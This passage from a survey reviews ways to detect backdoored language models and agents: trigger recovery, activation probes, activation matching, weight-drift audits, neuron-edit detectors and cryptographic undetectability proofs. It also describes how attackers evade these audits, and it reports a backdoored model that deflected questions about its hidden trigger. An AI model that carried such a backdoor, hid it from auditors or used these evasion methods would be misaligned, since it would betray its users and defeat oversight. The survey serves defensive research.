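A model that has learned to misbehave after a trigger can't necessarily name the trigger when given a description of the misbehaviour. Shen and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on reversed examples, in which the model is given a response and has to produce the prompt, but this hardly helped. Even with 200 guesses per prompt, the average overlap between the best guess and the real trigger was 0.02 for one model and 0.042 for another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

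They then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the training program attaches it to ten prompts that the model would normally refuse. The reward is higher for triggers that produce the payload on more of these prompts and for shorter triggers. The guesses improved abruptly within a few training steps. Across five types of backdoor, a filter that used the recovered triggers identified triggered inputs with 95.6% accuracy on average. Training the models to respond normally to those triggers reduced attack success by an average of 73%.

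Shen and colleagues call this "self-awareness", but it is also a search in which the model learns to make better guesses. The auditor can test each guess on new prompts, so they don't have to trust what the model reports. This matters for a model like the shell-triggered one, which learned to deflect questions about its hidden command.

The published method would be poorly suited to a tool list because it attaches text to a prompt and favours short proposals. An auditor could have the model propose tool lists instead and load each one into a harness. For the CronList backdoor, the reward would stay near zero until a proposal included both the tool and the string, so the model would have almost nothing to learn from.

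### Reading activations while the model runs

A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A linear probe turns them into a score:

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the model, w is a direction the probe has learned and b is a constant. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained probes to predict when sleeper agents were about to misbehave. They got w from generic pairs of contrasting texts that didn't include the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes reached an AUROC above 99%, so a randomly chosen triggered run would score higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time.

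These results are from older models that only wrote text, and an attacker who knows about a probe could train a model to evade it. A probe also can't find a trigger that never appears. A monitor for tool calls has the same limit, but a probe could raise an alarm before the model emits the call. An auditor could easily meet the trigger condition for the shell-triggered backdoor by giving the model a shell, but it is less clear whether a probe based on generic texts would respond to one memorised command.

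A feature that detects a trigger may not be the one that causes the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed sequence. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language. Suppressing certain other features could stop the switch, and some could cause it without the trigger.

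The researchers found these features by comparing triggered prompts with other prompts, so they had to know the trigger. The same comparison could help show what a model with a tool-list backdoor has learned. If one feature is active for a shell under any name and description, and controls the payload, the model is probably responding to the concept of a shell rather than to particular wording.

Activation-matched fine-tuning tries to find unusual inputs without knowing the trigger. The auditor takes a clean model and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but gets no examples of its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and scores each prompt by

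s(x) = Σₗ [1 − cos(hₗ(x), h′ₗ(x))]

where hₗ and h′ₗ are the activations of the two models at layer l. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction, so a high score means that the models process the prompt differently.

The experimenters scored 518 groups of prompts. The second and third columns below show the average score in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the ten highest-ranked groups pointed to the backdoor. Random ranking would score 0.01 or 0.02.

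| Trigger | Score with trigger | Score for near misses | Quality of top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.74 |
| Disclosure of emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| Claim to work for the federal government plus a policy question | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| Deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.34 |

The experimenters made the first four backdoors themselves. The one that needed two conditions was the hardest to identify from the top ten, and its near misses scored closest to its real trigger. This suggests that compound triggers, such as CronList plus a string, are harder to identify, though it is only one example. A language model wrote the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the experimenters had specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, so a defender's own prompts might be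 less revealing.

This comparison is harder when the trigger is a common tool, such as a shell. If the matching prompts include a shell, the clean model will learn to reproduce the suspect's triggered activations, and the difference between the models will disappear. But if the prompts include no tools, almost any agent session may look unusual. An auditor could match the models on sessions with many different tools, leave one tool out, and see whether adding it produces an unusually large difference. This would take a separate fine-tuning run for each tool or class of tools.

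### Comparing the weights with a known base

Most of the backdoored agents began as a public model, so an auditor can often examine what the attacker changed. Any fine-tuning changes the weights, however, and the difficulty is telling a backdoor from ordinary training. *SilentCall* tested an audit that compares the suspect's drift from its base with that of a model trained in the same way on clean data. It measures drift with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

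D = maximum over v of |F(v) − F₀(v)|

where F(v) is the share of weights in one matrix that are no greater than v, and F₀(v) is the same share in the base model. The audit uses the largest D across all the matrices it measures.

| Model | Largest D, clean data only | Largest D, backdoored | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8B | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

The backdoored models drifted further than the clean ones, even when the experimenters compared them after the same number of training steps. Activations on 500 untriggered prompts were less informative. By that measure, the backdoored model had drifted 1.20 times as far as the clean one at 8 billion parameters, and only 1.04 times as far at 4 billion.

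No single cut-off would work for both sizes, because the larger clean model drifted more than four times as far as the smaller backdoored one. The auditor therefore needs the base model, the suspect's training recipe and suitable clean data. *SilentCall* describes this as practical for a model hub but not for an ordinary user. An attacker could publish a false recipe, and the experimenters did not test how far the recipe can be from the true one before the audit fails. It is also hard to say how much drift varies by chance without several clean models of each size.

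The audit measures the size of a change without interpreting it. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to translate such changes into words. Their best method takes the difference between the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, finds the directions in which the fine-tuned model's output changed most, and lists the tokens that those directions promote. In 11 of 12 settings, the first ten tokens included a word describing the hidden behaviour. All the fine-tuned models they tested were based on Qwen3.5-4B, which is also the base of the smaller CronList model.

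A real auditor would not know which word to look for. In a coding agent, ordinary fine-tuning would also promote words from shell commands, so those in a payload might not stand out. Attackers can also evade the comparison. Petrowitsch and colleagues hid backdoors from their weight-based methods by rearranging a model's internal units without changing its behavior. Comparing activations and outputs still worked in that case, but failed when the attacker had trained the model to behave like the base model on untriggered prompts, so no method resisted both evasions.

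Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for triggers by ranking tokens by how strongly the changed weights respond to them. When the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data, the real trigger ranked first or second. But it ranked just as highly in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The method therefore shows which tokens a model has learned to respond to, whether or not they lead to a payload. Fine-tuning on benign Claude Code sessions might make CronList rank highly too.

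### Detecting edited neurons

Lazarus installs a backdoor by rewriting a few neurons in the last layer, which leaves a different kind of trace. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for it that needs no base model for comparison. They collected 114 edited and 103 unedited models and calculated five features of each model's last layer. Three features are based on the attack's design, such as whether a neuron's output weights are unusually large and point towards one particular token. The other two are based on how AI auditors recognised edits, and measure whether the size of a neuron's weights is unusual for its layer.

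A classifier that combined all five features flagged 32 of 35 edited test models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. Even at 9.7%, a hub that scanned 1,000 models, one of them edited, would get about 97 false alarms. The edited models in the training and test sets came from the same three originals, so the results don't show how well the detector would work on models edited from a different original.

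Zeng and colleagues also gave each model to two AI auditors, which had two hours to inspect the weights and run the model:

| Auditor | Edited models judged edited | Edited models judged clean | Clean models judged edited | Clean models judged clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 41.2% | 1.9% | 93.2% |

In the remaining cases, the auditors reached no decision. An "edited" verdict from either auditor was strong evidence, since both rarely gave it to a clean model. Astra never judged any model clean. Opus judged 47 of the 114 edited models clean, so its "clean" verdicts are much weaker evidence than its "edited" ones.

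None of this shows that the detector would find a backdoor installed by fine-tuning. Lazarus makes large changes to a few neurons in the last layer, and the detector scores a model by its most unusual neurons there. Fine-tuning spreads smaller changes across many layers. In *SilentCall*, the largest shifts were in early layers, which the Lazarus detector doesn't examine.

The weight-distribution audit, by contrast, can miss an edit to only a few neurons. In one of the models that Zeng and colleagues edited, the attack changed seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the layer, or about 0.06%. Changing that share of a matrix can move D by at most 0.0006, a fifth of the drift that clean fine-tuning caused in the smaller *SilentCall* model. An auditor who has the base model could still find the edit by comparing the two models neuron by neuron.

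### What cryptography says about undetectable backdoors

Better detectors can't solve the problem completely, because some backdoors are provably undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and colleagues proved this for two kinds of tester in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

One result concerns a tester who can run a model but not see its weights. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a secret key can create. The attacker takes any classifier f and builds

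g(x) = the attacker's answer if x contains a valid signature, and f(x) otherwise

A tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which g and f differ. If no efficient algorithm can do that, no efficient tester can find the backdoor by running the model. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures.

The other result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and training data, but it applies only to certain simple networks that rely on randomly chosen features. The attacker draws these features from a distribution that looks random but has a hidden structure, which the attacker can use to change the network's answers. In the main construction, telling these features apart from honestly chosen ones would require solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because it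 is connected to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Later work extended these ideas to language models. In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (2024), Draguns, Gritsevskiy, Motwani and colleagues built cryptographic checks into a transformer, the type of network used in current language models. A defender with the weights may notice the unusual circuit but can't feasibly find an input that activates it. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis, Karbasi, Oikonomou and colleagues showed how to hide the backdoor's existence as well. Their method requires a much more demanding tool, indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs a scrambled version came from.

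These assumptions are unproven. A proof that P = NP, meaning that any problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, would break them, but that question is still open. A faster algorithm for a hard problem would not necessarily break them, because the signature construction requires only that forgery takes more than polynomial time, and an algorithm can be faster than exponential but still slower than polynomial. The attacker might need longer keys, depending on how fast the algorithm was in practice. A weakness in one signature scheme would matter less, because the attacker could use a different one.

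The theorems show that an attacker could build an undetectable backdoor, not that the backdoors in the published experiments are undetectable. The signature construction works only if the attacker alone can produce the trigger. A shell in the tool list does not meet this requirement, because ordinary users give their agents shells and a tester can do the same. An attacker who wants a backdoor to activate without further involvement therefore has to give up the protection of the signature construction.

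The CronList design could in theory use a signed message instead of its fixed string, but the model would then have to verify the signature, a long, exact calculation that ordinary fine-tuning is unlikely to teach. Triggers learned from examples are often imprecise, as the response to single tokens of the deployment tag shows. The proof for testers who can see the weights also doesn't cover transformers trained on text in the usual way, and backdoors in such models have left traces in memorised data, weights and occasional misfires. A monitor can still block the call even if the trigger is perfectly hidden, because the payload is visible once the model emits it.
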